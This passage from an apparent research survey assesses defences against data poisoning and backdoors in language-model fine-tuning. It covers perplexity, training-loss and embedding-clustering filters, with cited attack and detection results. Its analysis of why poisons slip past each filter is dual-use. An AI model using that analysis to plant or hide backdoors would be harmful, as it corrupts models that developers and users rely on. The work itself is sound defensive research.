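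Removing the lowest-perplexity examples as well would put the model-written sources in a mixed dataset at risk. The "persona" sets, all written by language models, make up 30% of the Tulu 3 mixture. A filter for suspiciously smooth text cannot distinguish an advertisement from an algebra solution when both are smoothly written.

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) describes the same problem for documents that a model looks up before it answers a question. An attacker plants passages among these documents to spoil the answers. With Llama-2-7B as the reference model, the planted passages for one set of questions, NQ, had a mean perplexity of 12.2 and a standard deviation of 2.1, while the clean passages had a mean of 29.0 and a standard deviation of 101.1. A cut-off 2.5 standard deviations above the clean mean would be about 282, or about 23 times the mean for planted passages. Ranking by perplexity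 put a random planted passage and a random clean one in the right order only 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

For a second set, HotpotQA, the means were almost equal, at 13.3 for clean passages and 13.1 for planted ones, yet the ranking was right 76.0% of the time. A few extreme passages pull the clean mean upwards, so averages can mislead in either direction. This is also a reason to be cautious about the figures of 7.8 and 14.1, which Chaudhari and colleagues report without the spread.

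### Whole files and single tokens in code

Code is worth treating separately, partly because it is a large share of current mixtures and its examples are long. In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) poisoned a dataset of about 3 GB of Python files from public repositories so that a code-completion model would suggest insecure code whenever a file contained a certain comment. For the tests of perplexity, they poisoned about 2% of the data and used the smallest model in the CodeGen family of code models, which has 350 million parameters.

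They tried three scores. $S_c$ is the perplexity of a file under the clean model, as in an ordinary perplexity filter. $S_p$ is the inverse of the file's perplexity under a model already trained on the poisoned data, so the files that this model predicts best score highest. The idea is that poisons share text, which the model memorises. $S_1$ looks for one surprising token right after a predictable one:

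$$S_1 = \max_i \frac{\mathrm{PPL}_i}{\mathrm{PPL}_{i-1}},$$

where $\mathrm{PPL}_i$ is the perplexity of token $i$ alone, or one divided by its probability.

The table includes random removal for comparison. The ranges for $S_p$ cover nine of the ten attacks; it did much worse on the tenth.

| Score | Poisons caught by removing 2% of the data | Data removed to catch 80% of poisons |
|---|---|---|
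| Random removal | 2% | 80% |
| $S_c$ (clean model) | 3.2% at best | at least 48% |
| $S_p$ (poisoned model), many near-duplicates | 47% to 60% | 2.8% to 5.7% |
| $S_p$, near-duplicates removed (one attack) | 1% | about 72% |
| $S_1$ (jumps between tokens) | very few | more than 50% |

$S_c$ fails because the files are long. Suppose a file of 1,000 tokens has a perplexity of 3.52, the average that Rubel and colleagues measured for clean Python under a small CodeGen model. Replacing one typical token with a random one from a vocabulary of 50,000 raises the average loss by about 0.01 and the perplexity to about 3.55. Clean files differ from one another by far more than that. Their median perplexity was only 2.37, so a minority must have perplexities well above the average.

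$S_p$ got good results mostly because it detected repetition. The poisons were altered copies of only 40 files, and a model trained on dozens of near-copies predicts them very well. When Rubel and colleagues built one of the attacks from distinct files instead, the attack still worked, but removing the top 2% caught only 1% of the poisons, which is worse than chance. Catching 80% meant discarding about 72% of the data, hardly better than removing files at random. A search for near-duplicates would have been a simpler way to find the repetition.

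Repetition isn't a reliable sign of poisoning in a mixed dataset either. A model trained on the Tulu 3 mixture may memorise the answers to the mixture's repeated hardcoded prompts, just as this model memorised the copied files.

$S_1$ probably fails because ordinary code is full of such jumps. The word "import" at the start of a line makes a space nearly certain, but the module name after it could be almost anything. A similar jump occurs between a quotation mark and the text inside it. Looking at single tokens avoids the dilution in $S_c$, but it makes every unusual name in a clean file a candidate.

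### Comparing a line with the rest of its file

*Beyond Natural Language Perplexity* (Tsai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes DePA, a method that looks for dead code line by line, as a compromise between examining whole files and individual tokens. Dead code has no effect on what a program does, but attackers can use a piece of it, such as a loop that never runs, as a trigger.

DePA deletes each of a file's $n$ lines in turn and measures the perplexity $P_i$ of what is left, together with the description of the task. The score of line $i$ is the average over the versions in which that line is still present:

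$$s_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} P_j.$$

It flags a line if $s_i$ is more than $T$ standard deviations above the file's mean score, with $T = 1.5$ by default, and it flags the file if it flags any line. A little algebra makes the rule clearer. With $\bar P$ for the mean of the $P_i$ and $\sigma_P$ for their standard deviation, the condition is the same as

$$\frac{\bar P - P_i}{\sigma_P} > T.$$

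A line is suspicious if deleting it lowers the perplexity much more than deleting other lines does. This is ONION's idea applied to lines, with a threshold that adapts to each file. (The published pseudocode also squares $s_i$ before the comparison, which doesn't change the order of the lines.)

The adaptive threshold is attractive for mixed data because it does not penalize a source for having generally high perplexity. If every $P_i$ in one file is ten times as large as in another, the factor cancels. Of the other perplexity scores in this section, only $S_1$, which is also a ratio, has this property.

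Tsai and colleagues put dead code into 5% of the programs in sets of Python exercises and compared DePA with two versions of ONION that use code models. They report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on two sets of short programs:

| Measure | DePA | ONION, across versions |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for finding poisoned programs | 0.28 | 0.09 to 0.14 |
| Random poisoned program ranked above random clean one | 80% | 50% to 61% |
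| Accuracy in locating the inserted code | 0.85 | 0.20 to 0.41 |

Flagging every program would give an F1 of 0.095 at this poisoning rate, so ONION was close to useless here. DePA is clearly better, especially at finding the inserted lines within a program, but an F1 of 0.28 is still low for a filter that deletes data. For example, if it caught 80% of the poisoned programs, its precision would be 17% and it would also flag about a fifth of the clean programs.

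The file-relative threshold causes many of these false alarms, because every file has a line that stands out most. If the effects of deleting lines followed a bell curve, the chance that a clean program contains a line beyond 1.5 standard deviations would be about 50% for nine lines and 85% for 27. The real figures evidently differ, but longer programs should still be more prone to false alarms. The two sets with F1 scores average only eight to nine lines per program. Raising $T$ to 1.9 improved the F1 to 0.45, and a threshold that also depends on the number of lines might improve it further.

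DePA would need some adaptation before a defender could use it on a whole mixture. Tsai and colleagues tested it only on Python and expect difficulty with languages that put several statements on a line, or with statements that run over several lines. It might work on sentences instead of lines in chat, and on steps in mathematical solutions, but this is untested. DePA also looks for a foreign part inside an otherwise normal example, so it could miss a response that is slanted throughout, where no single line need stand out.

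### Perplexity across domains

The danger to mixed data depends on how much perplexity differs among the clean sources, relative to the difference between clean and poisoned text. No published work appears to report perplexity for code, mathematics, chat, refusals and poisons under one model. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) comes closest in breadth. It measures perplexity on 11 text collections, including school mathematics, code, news, law and questions in several languages, but it does so to compare training methods and includes no chat, refusals or poisons.

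The figures that do exist come from different experiments:

| Clean text | Reference model | Clean average | Poisoned or planted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses from 20 language tasks | Gemma2-27B | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| NQ passages | Llama-2-7B | 29.0 | 12.2 |
| HotpotQA passages | Llama-2-7B | 13.3 | 13.1 |
| Python files | CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 3.52 | not reported |
| Python files | CodeGen, 6 billion parameters | 2.77 | not reported |

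Only the two rows for Llama-2-7B allow a direct comparison between sources. The average perplexities of clean passages from NQ and HotpotQA differ by 15.7, although both sources consist of passages for answering factual questions. Within HotpotQA, the averages for clean and planted passages differ by only 0.2. A few NQ passages with extreme perplexity may account for much of the gap between the sources, but a filter that removes high scores would remove those clean passages first. Sources as different as Python and casual conversation could easily differ more.

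Code isn't obviously the higher or the lower scorer. Google's warning suggests that it scores higher, but the CodeGen figures are the lowest in the table. The rows are not strictly comparable, because models split text into tokens differently, but both claims could be true. Code has long stretches of brackets, indentation and repeated names, which a model trained on a lot of code predicts well. A model that has seen little code will not, and a short snippet in a user's prompt has fewer such stretches than a whole file. The defender's choice of reference model may therefore determine whether code ranks at the top or the bottom.

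A single perplexity cut-off for a mixed dataset would remove many clean code examples if code had the highest perplexity in the mixture, and would let poisoned code through if code had the lowest. For example, with a cut-off of 30, a 1,000-token program with a perplexity of 3.5 would need about 225 random tokens added before the filter removed it. With a separate cut-off for code, far fewer would be enough.

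Ranking examples by perplexity could put two safety datasets at opposite ends. Zhang and colleagues measured losses on four harmful prompts. If those losses are averages per token, they correspond to a perplexity of about 850 for a fixed refusal and 3.4 for safe responses written for each prompt.

Differences between individual examples may matter as much as differences between domains. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) used an attack to alter the prompts of 21 examples from two tasks and measured their perplexity with Qwen2.5. The attack raised the average perplexity of only 9 examples, and perplexity varied so much between examples that any single threshold would often be wrong. One pass of a reference model over a public mixture such as Tulu 3 would be enough to measure both the average perplexity of each source and the spread within it.

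## Filters that use training loss

A perplexity filter with a fixed reference model gives an example the same score however often the defender runs it, but the score from a loss filter depends on how long its model has trained on the suspect dataset. If $\theta_t$ stands for the model's parameters after $t$ epochs (passes through the dataset), the score of an example with prompt $x$ and response $y$ is

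$$s_t(x,y) = L_{\theta_t}(x,y),$$

the average token loss on the response. Training lowers the loss on most examples, but at very different rates. The same example can rank near the top after one epoch and near the bottom after three.

Some defences remove the examples with the highest loss, on the theory that poisoned examples contradict the rest of the data and take longer to learn. Others look for examples whose loss falls unusually fast, on the theory that models quickly learn to give a fixed response to a trigger. Some experiments support each theory.

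### Removing the highest losses

Wan and colleagues introduced high-loss filtering to instruction tuning. They trained Tk-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. Five datasets are for classifying the sentiment of reviews or poems, and five are for detecting toxic, insulting or otherwise abusive comments. The 100 poisoned examples were negative texts that mentioned James Bond but were labeled positive. After ten epochs, the model gave the positive label to 92.8% of negative test texts that mentioned James Bond.

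They trained for only two epochs, computed the loss on every training example and removed those with the highest loss. The top 6.3% contained half of the poisons. Retraining on the remaining data cut the misclassification rate to 35.2% and lowered validation accuracy by 3.0%. The filter removed roughly 315 of about 5,000 examples, including 50 poisons, so its precision was about 16%, eight times the share of poisons in the dataset. The perplexity ranking that Wallace and colleagues tried on film reviews had a precision about four times the share of poisons.

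Wan and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on which checkpoint, or saved state of the model, is used to compute the losses. The precision column below is calculated from their figures.

| Epochs before scoring | Data removed to catch half of the poisons | Approximate precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 16% |
| 6 | 53.2% | 2% |

Loss separates poisoned from clean examples only after a moderate amount of training, because every example has a high loss early on and the poisons also reach a low loss later. At six epochs, the filter did slightly worse than random removal. Two epochs worked because the model had begun to learn the tasks but not yet the attack, which succeeded only 21.4% of the time. A defender could also stop at two epochs and use that model, though its validation accuracy is 4.5% lower than after ten epochs. Filtering and retraining gave slightly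 better accuracy than stopping early, but the attack succeeded more often.

This dataset had several tasks but was much less varied than a mixture like Tulu 3. Every response was a short label, and the dataset had no code, mathematics, open-ended chat or refusals. Wan and colleagues also ran attacks on a set of 756 tasks but did not test the filter there. Short labels probably help the filter, because a longer response would dilute the effect of a wrong word.

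### When poisons have the lowest losses

In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) applied the same filter to three newer attacks and got the reverse ranking. Their tasks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions), TweetEval (tweet sentiment) and FalseReject (harmless requests that touch on sensitive topics). They fine-tuned on the poisoned data for two epochs, then compared the poisons' losses with those of an equal number of clean examples from the same task. They also tested a perplexity filter that used GPT-2 to score the prompts.

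| Task | Poisoned response | Poisons in the training set | AUROC, loss | AUROC, perplexity | Caught by perplexity at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | always the first option | 1,000 of 20,000 | 0.029 | 0.414 | 2.80% |
| TweetEval | always "negative" | 1,000 of 10,000 | 0.000 | 0.098 | 0% |
| FalseReject | a refusal | 266 of 13,300 | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0% |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random poison $z_p$ scores higher than a random clean example $z_c$, with ties counted as half:

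$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(z_p) > s(z_c)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(s(z_p) = s(z_c)\big).$$

A perfect filter has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means that nearly every poison scores below nearly every clean example, so the score separates the two groups but in the wrong order. Reversing the score's sign changes an AUROC of $A$ to $1-A$, so a filter that removed the lowest losses would have had AUROCs of 0.971, 1.000 and 1.000. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering in the opposite direction may help.

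After two epochs, Wan and colleagues' model had seen 200 poisoned responses, counting repeats, while these models had seen between 532 and 2,000. The new backdoors already worked 92% to 100% of the time. The number of epochs is therefore a poor guide to when to compute the score, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't directly measure how well the attack is working.

The poisoned responses were also easier to learn than the real tasks, because "always say negative when the text is about AI" is a simple rule, while the sentiment of an ordinary tweet can be ambiguous. After training on the poisoned data, Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered 73.8% of the TweetEval test and 63.6% of the MMLU test, so many clean training examples probably still had a substantial loss.

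At a 5% false positive rate, the perplexity filter caught less than the 5% of poisons that random guessing would catch. Median perplexity was 24.65 for the clean MMLU prompts and 233.11 for the clean tweets. Wu and colleagues ranked each task separately, but a single cut-off for the pooled tasks would remove clean tweets long before clean exam questions.

None of this establishes that a low-loss filter would work on a mixed dataset. FalseReject comes closest, since 12,000 of its 13,300 training examples came from Tulu 3. But the other clean examples all had helpful responses, and Wu and colleagues do not say which clean examples they used in the comparison. If few of those were refusals, the test could not show whether low loss distinguishes a planted refusal from a legitimate one.

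In another test with refusals, filtering by loss worked only about as well as random removal. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack that teaches a model to refuse questions about a chosen group or topic. The researchers trained Llama-7B for six epochs on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned. Removing the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisoned examples. The researchers suggest that models with safety training already know how to refuse, so planted refusals don't produce high loss. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on the same 100 prompts with either refusals or unfamiliar answers, and the refusals needed smaller parameter updates.

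That explanation is plausible, but Wan and colleagues' filter had also stopped working on mislabelled reviews by six epochs, so the test cannot separate the effect of refusals from the effect of late scoring. If poisoned examples start with higher losses than clean ones and end with lower losses, then at some point in between, loss must hardly distinguish the two.

### Isolating what the model learns fastest

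Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, based a defence on how quickly models learn poisoned examples. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean images. The loss on poisoned images fell faster for every attack, and for six of them it was almost zero after two epochs. With one of the attacks, they also varied the share of poisons from 1% to 10%, and the loss on the poisons fell faster when there were more of them. They argue that an attacker can't easily avoid this rapid fall in loss, because a trigger that the model learns slowly needs more poisons to work.

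Li and colleagues found that removing the examples with the lowest loss early in training was ineffective, partly because some poisons have high losses even though their average loss is low, and some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisons. Filtering later in training doesn't solve the problem, because many clean images also have low losses by then. At epoch 20, poisons made up 26% of the lowest-loss 1% in CIFAR-10, 89% in a traffic sign dataset and 21% in a subset of ImageNet.

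To widen the gap, they changed the training objective. If $\ell$ is the loss on an example, training minimises

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5.$$

Training proceeds as usual while an example's loss is above 0.5, but below that the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. This keeps clean examples from settling at very low losses, but the model learns the trigger so readily that many poisons still reach them. With this change, the 1% of examples with the lowest loss were all poisons in all three datasets.

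The isolated 1% of examples were all poisoned, but they made up only a tenth of the poisons. When Li and colleagues deleted them and retrained from scratch, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. Deleting 20% instead lowered the success rate to 11.2%. Their full method keeps the isolated 1% and ends with a phase that raises the model's loss on those examples, so that it unlearns the link between trigger and response. This reduced the success rate to 3.0%. The full method is also less sensitive to timing than a plain filter, with success rates between 1.1% and 4.1% for the same attack when the examples were isolated at epoch 10, 20, 30 or 40. Later methods modify the isolation step, including one, summarized in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), that reduces false positives in stages.

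Li and colleagues' datasets contain only labelled images, whereas a mixed instruction dataset has many clean examples that a model can learn very quickly. None of the experiments above included a low-loss filter on such a mixture, so the likely false positives below are inferences from how loss behaves.

- Stock refusals, which Zhang and colleagues' models learned within about 100 training steps.
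- Duplicates, such as Tulu 3's repeated hardcoded prompts, each of which a model would see 20 times in two epochs.
- Short answers in a fixed format, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, when the model already knows the answer.
- Tool calls that mostly copy function names and arguments from the prompt.

Even a small group of this kind could outnumber the poisons. Suppose 0.1% of the examples in a dataset the size of the Tulu 3 mixture, about 940, were poisons, and a tenth of its 111,000 safety prompts had stock refusals with equally low losses. A filter that removed all of both groups would have a precision of about 8%.

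Unlearning could do more harm here than deletion, because if the isolated examples were legitimate refusals, raising the loss on them would train the model not to refuse. On image datasets without poisons, the full method lowered accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, but average accuracy on images is a poor measure of the risk to one behaviour.

### Loss in different domains

High-loss filters have a different set of likely false positives. Two studies of how to mix training data measured loss by domain. *DomainPilot* (Zhang, 2026) tracked training loss while fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and Xing, 2025) measured the loss of Llama-3.2-3B on held-out examples. Both studies fitted curves to their measurements, and the table gives the floor that each curve approaches.

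| Domain | Qwen3-1.7B, training loss | Llama-3.2-3B, validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chat or instruction following | 1.16 | 1.10 |
| Agent tasks | 1.93 | not measured |
| Code or software engineering | 1.99 | 1.27 |
| Science | 2.00 | not measured |
| Mathematics | 2.12 | 1.49 |

Chat has the lowest loss and mathematics the highest in both columns, although the models and datasets differ. These figures are domain averages from studies that included no poisoned examples. They still suggest that a high-loss filter applied to the pooled data would remove a larger share of the mathematics examples than of the chat examples, even late in training.

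More data would not necessarily close the gap in loss between domains. With 660,000 training tokens from each domain, the fitted formula for Llama-3.2-3B gives losses of about 1.68 for instruction following, 1.81 for code and 1.92 for mathematics. Tripling a domain's data lowers its loss by only 0.02 to 0.03.

The loss on a single example is harder to interpret. Zhang points out that a high value can reflect noise, difficulty, new information or the instability of short texts. Short texts are less stable because their loss is averaged over fewer tokens. If token losses were independent and equally variable, the average over $T$ tokens would have a standard deviation proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so one-token answers would vary 20 times as much as 400-token ones. Tokens in real text are not independent, but clean short answers should still be common at both ends of a ranking by loss.

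The domain figures also suggest a problem with using Li and colleagues' modified objective on text. Their threshold of 0.5 suits images that a classifier can learn to label with near certainty. Typical chat or mathematics responses have average losses well above 0.5, so the modification would mostly affect stock phrases and other easy text. A defender would probably need a different threshold for each source.

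### No single right checkpoint

The best time to score an example depends on how fast the model learns each source, and the evidence on speed is weaker than the evidence on levels. Zhang's curves include a speed for each domain, but they fit the measurements poorly, explaining only 18% to 64% of the variation. For four of the five domains, the part of the curve that should decline is almost zero, so its estimated speed means little.

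Koh, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *mSFT*, provide better evidence that sources differ, although they measured validation accuracy instead of training loss. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on ten datasets of equal size. Accuracy peaked at epoch 1.25 on AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems) and at epoch 2.75 on SciQ (science questions), so a defender can't assume that mathematics is always the slow source. Across several models, dropping one dataset also shifted the peaks of the others by 0.91 epochs on average, so a checkpoint that works for one mixture may be wrong after the developer adds or removes a source.

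An invented example shows how the ranking could change. Suppose that the average loss on each kind of example falls from a starting value $a$ towards a floor $b$ as

$$L(t) = b + (a-b)\,e^{-t/c},$$

where $t$ is the number of epochs and a smaller $c$ means faster learning. The poisons pair a repeated trigger with a fixed response, and the mixture also contains clean stock refusals.

| Kind of example | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Loss at 0.25 epochs | At 0.5 | At 1 | At 2 |
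|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Hard mathematics | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2 | 2.89 | 2.80 | 2.65 | 2.43 |
| Stock refusals | 6.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Poisons | 7.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.25 | 2.58 | 0.95 | 0.13 |

Before training, the poisons and the stock refusals both have losses near the top of the range, so a high-loss filter would remove both. After a quarter of an epoch, the model has learned the refusals, and the poisons have the highest losses. By half an epoch, the poisons have dropped below hard mathematics, which the model is still learning. After two epochs, they are near the bottom with the refusals. The high-loss filter therefore works only from about 0.1 to 0.45 epochs. The low-loss filter never works, because the refusals always have lower losses than the poisons. The example ignores the spread of losses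 within each group, which would make the groups harder to separate.

How long the high-loss filter works depends on the number of poisons. If there were a tenth as many and the model learned them a tenth as fast, their loss would stay above that of hard mathematics examples until nearly epoch 6, so the filter would work at an early checkpoint or a much later one. A defender who doesn't know how many poisons there are can't tell whether two epochs is too late. Wan and colleagues could identify a good checkpoint because they knew which examples were poisons.

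Recording each example's loss at many points during training would avoid relying on a single checkpoint. *SmallToLarge (S2L)* (Yang, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) does this to choose useful training data, not to find poisoned examples. It records the losses on a small model, groups examples with similar loss sequences and samples from every group. The groups largely carry over from a model with 70 million parameters to one with 2.8 billion, so the recording can take little compute. When a dataset has several sources, S2L groups the examples from each source separately.

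A defender could adapt this by looking for small groups with unusual loss histories. In the invented example, the poisons' loss history differs from those of chat and mathematics, even though no single checkpoint suits every number of poisons. However, the losses of the poisons and the stock refusals both start high and fall to almost zero. They fall at different speeds, perhaps only because the number of copies differs, so someone would still have to read the examples to tell which group the attacker planted. Yang and colleagues' sampling rule would be a poor defence because it takes similar numbers of examples from large and small groups, which could increase the share of poisons that form a small group of their own.

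## Filters that cluster embeddings

Perplexity and loss each reduce an example to a single number, whereas an embedding consists of hundreds or thousands. A filter can use embeddings to look for groups of examples that lie apart from the rest, even if none of them has an unusual perplexity or loss. This approach seems well suited to detecting poisoned examples, which often share a trigger, a response or both. The defender usually trains a model on the suspect dataset and uses the activations (the values the model computes internally) from a late layer as the embedding.

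The best-known filters come from image classification, where every training example has a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". All the poisons for one backdoor typically have the same label, and these filters examine one label at a time. Instruction datasets have free-form responses instead of labels, so a defender has to analyse the whole dataset at once or find another way to divide it.

### Activation clustering

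A classifier can give a poisoned and a clean example the same label for different reasons. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, use stop signs with a sticker on them as an example. If the training data labels these pictures as speed limits, the classifier still detects the features of a stop sign, along with the sticker. Its activations should therefore differ from those for real speed limit signs. The filter has four steps:

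1. Train a classifier on the suspect data.
2. Record the activations of its last hidden layer for every example, and sort them by label.
3. Compress the activations to about ten dimensions.
4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every example to the nearer of two centres.

K-means produces two clusters even from clean data, so the defender still has to work out whether one of them is poisoned. The simplest way is to compare their sizes. Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, and at worst 70 to 30, while a class that was 15% poisons split 85 to 15. A slower but more reliable way is to train a new classifier without one of the clusters and see how it labels the examples in that cluster. The new classifier gave most clean examples the label they already had in the dataset, and most poisons the label they had before the attack.

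The defender can also check how well two clusters fit the data. If $a$ is an example's average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, the example's silhouette score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

The average silhouette score over all examples is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. A negative average means examples tend to lie closer to another cluster than to their own. Clean classes scored at most 0.11. Most poisoned classes scored between 0.13 and 0.33, but two scored 0.09 and 0.10.

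With 10% of each class poisoned, the method correctly sorted 99.97% of handwritten digits into poisoned and clean, and it made no mistakes on film reviews with a nonsense word as the trigger. Its accuracy was 99.9% when Chen, Carvalho and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class. They suspect that the merged digits stayed close together because the classifier never had to learn the differences between them.

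### Spectral signatures

Instead of splitting a class, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each example by its position along the direction in which the class varies most. Let $h_i$ be the embedding of example $i$, $\bar h$ the average embedding of the class, and $v$ the top singular vector of the matrix with rows $h_i - \bar h$. This vector has length 1 and points in the direction of greatest variance. The outlier score is the squared projection onto it:

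$$\tau_i = \big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The filter removes the highest-scoring examples in each class, 1.5 times as many as the defender's upper estimate of the number of poisons.

The method works if the poisons are far enough from the clean examples to determine the direction of $v$. If $\varepsilon$ is the share of poisons, $\Delta$ the difference between the clean and poisoned averages, and $\Sigma_c$ and $\Sigma_p$ the covariances within the two groups, the covariance of the class is

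$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_c + \varepsilon\Sigma_p + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

This is the law of total variance again, now for vectors. The last term adds variance only along the line between the two averages. Tran and colleagues prove that the score separates the groups, apart from a small fraction of examples, if

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

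where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. With 10% poisons, the averages have to be about 7.7 standard deviations apart, and with 1% about 24.5. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, and the filter may work at smaller distances, but fewer poisons clearly make its task harder.

When Tran and colleagues added 500 poisons to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images, the filter missed at most 7 of them. After retraining, the attack succeeded about as often as it did on a model trained on clean data. They also merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" to test whether more varied clean data would make poisons harder to detect, and the filter still removed every poison from that class in eight tests. They caution that the method relies on clean and poisoned examples differing much more than clean examples differ among themselves.

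Later papers still describe computing the vector separately for each class. They include *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which concerns models of code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026).

### SPECTRE

The direction of greatest variance may have nothing to do with the poisons. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found this even within single classes of CIFAR-10. Against one attack, spectral signatures failed with about 64 to 256 poisons, a number often sufficient for the backdoor to work. The filter removed clean images instead of poisons, and the attack then succeeded more often than without any defence.

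SPECTRE corrects for this by whitening the embeddings, which means rescaling them so that the clean data varies equally in every direction. If $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are estimates of the mean and covariance of the clean data, the whitened embedding is

$$\tilde h_i = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h_i - \hat\mu).$$

SPECTRE rescales the embeddings so that clean examples vary about equally in every direction. This moves a group of poisons far from the centre if it lies in a direction where clean examples hardly varied before. The defender doesn't know which examples are clean, so SPECTRE estimates their variance with a robust estimator, which limits the influence of a small share of corrupted examples. An ordinary estimate would include the variance that the poisons add, and the rescaling would cancel it out. As *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022)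 points out, all directions would then have the same variance, so a search for the direction with the most variance would find the poisons only by chance.

Robust estimation needs many examples. The embeddings had 4,096 dimensions, but each class had only 5,000 images, so SPECTRE first projects the embeddings onto a smaller number of dimensions. After whitening, it computes the score

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^{\top} Q\, \tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2 - 1}\right),$$

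where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened embeddings. With $\alpha = 0$, the score depends only on an example's distance from the centre. With a very large $\alpha$, it depends only on the direction of greatest variance. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$ as a compromise. In three tests with about 500, 250 and 62 poisons, this left 0, 30 and 5 of them in the data, compared with 118, 97 and 5 for the single direction.

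### What the labels contribute

Poisons make up a larger share of the data when a filter can search one label at a time. In CIFAR-10, 250 poisons are about 5% of one class but only 0.5% of the whole dataset. By the formula for spectral signatures, a tenfold drop in the share of poisons multiplies the required distance between the clean and poisoned means by about 3.2. SPECTRE also needs labels because it has to identify the attacked label before it looks for poisons.

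Labels also let a filter examine one class at a time, which keeps differences between classes, such as cats and trucks, out of the calculation. If a defender ran activation clustering on a whole mixture such as Tulu 3, the two clusters might well separate code from prose, or refusals from helpful answers. The size test would then be misleading, because safety prompts make up 11.8% of that mixture and could look like a cluster of poisons. The retraining test has no direct equivalent for instruction data, because there is no original label for a new model to recover.

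The tests with merged classes offer limited reassurance about mixed instruction datasets. A classifier that gives 7, 8 and 9 the same label can ignore the differences between them, but an instruction-tuned model has to write Python for one prompt and decline another, so its activations must preserve the differences between prompts. This is a deduction from how the training works, though it fits the results for speech models below.

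The guarantee for SPECTRE's robust estimator also assumes that clean data follows a single multivariate Gaussian. A mixed dataset probably looks more like several separate clusters, some of them tiny.

### CUBE on question-answering data

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) proposed CUBE for text classification in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, where the benchmark datasets have only two or four classes. CUBE trains a model on the suspect data and records each example's last hidden state, the activations of the final layer. It reduces these activations to a few dimensions and clusters them with HDBSCAN, which finds regions where points lie close together. Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN doesn't need the number of clusters set in advance and can leave isolated points unclustered. CUBE keeps the largest cluster and removes the rest of the examples as outliers.

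In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) ran CUBE on four question-answering datasets with 3,401 to 5,000 training examples each. They poisoned 10% of the examples with one of three triggers. The poisoned responses consisted of the normal answer, which averaged about five tokens, followed by an invitation to click a link.

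CUBE caught between 99.7% and 100% of the poisoned examples in every test, but also removed many clean ones. The ranges below cover the three triggers, and the precision column is calculated from recall and F1.

| Dataset | F1, Vicuna-7B | Precision, Vicuna-7B | Silhouette, Vicuna-7B | F1, Llama-2-7B | Silhouette, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 21% to 24% | 12% to 14% | −0.09 to −0.01 | 40% to 50% | 0.54 to 0.67 |
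| FreebaseQA | 39% to 41% | 24% to 26% | 0.31 to 0.50 | 36% to 39% | 0.50 to 0.65 |
| NQ | 50% to 66% | 33% to 49% | 0.39 to 0.59 | 25% to 70% | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| CoQA | 30% to 33% | 18% to 20% | 0.37 to 0.44 | 31% to 34% | 0.49 to 0.52 |

In the test on WebQA with Vicuna and a fixed sentence as the trigger, CUBE removed all 340 poisoned examples, but also about 2,200 of the 3,061 clean ones. Retraining on the rest lowered the attack success rate from 98.7% to 0%, but accuracy on clean questions also fell, from 47.8% to 30.4%. On the other datasets, accuracy fell much less, usually by a few percentage points.

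The negative silhouette scores on WebQA mean that the examples CUBE removed did not form a separate group from those it kept, and many examples were closer to the other group than to their own. But a positive score is not good evidence that the filter worked. With Llama-2, the scores on WebQA were as high as 0.67, yet at least two thirds of the removed examples were clean. The silhouette score measures how well the clusters separate, and they can separate because of something other than poisoning.

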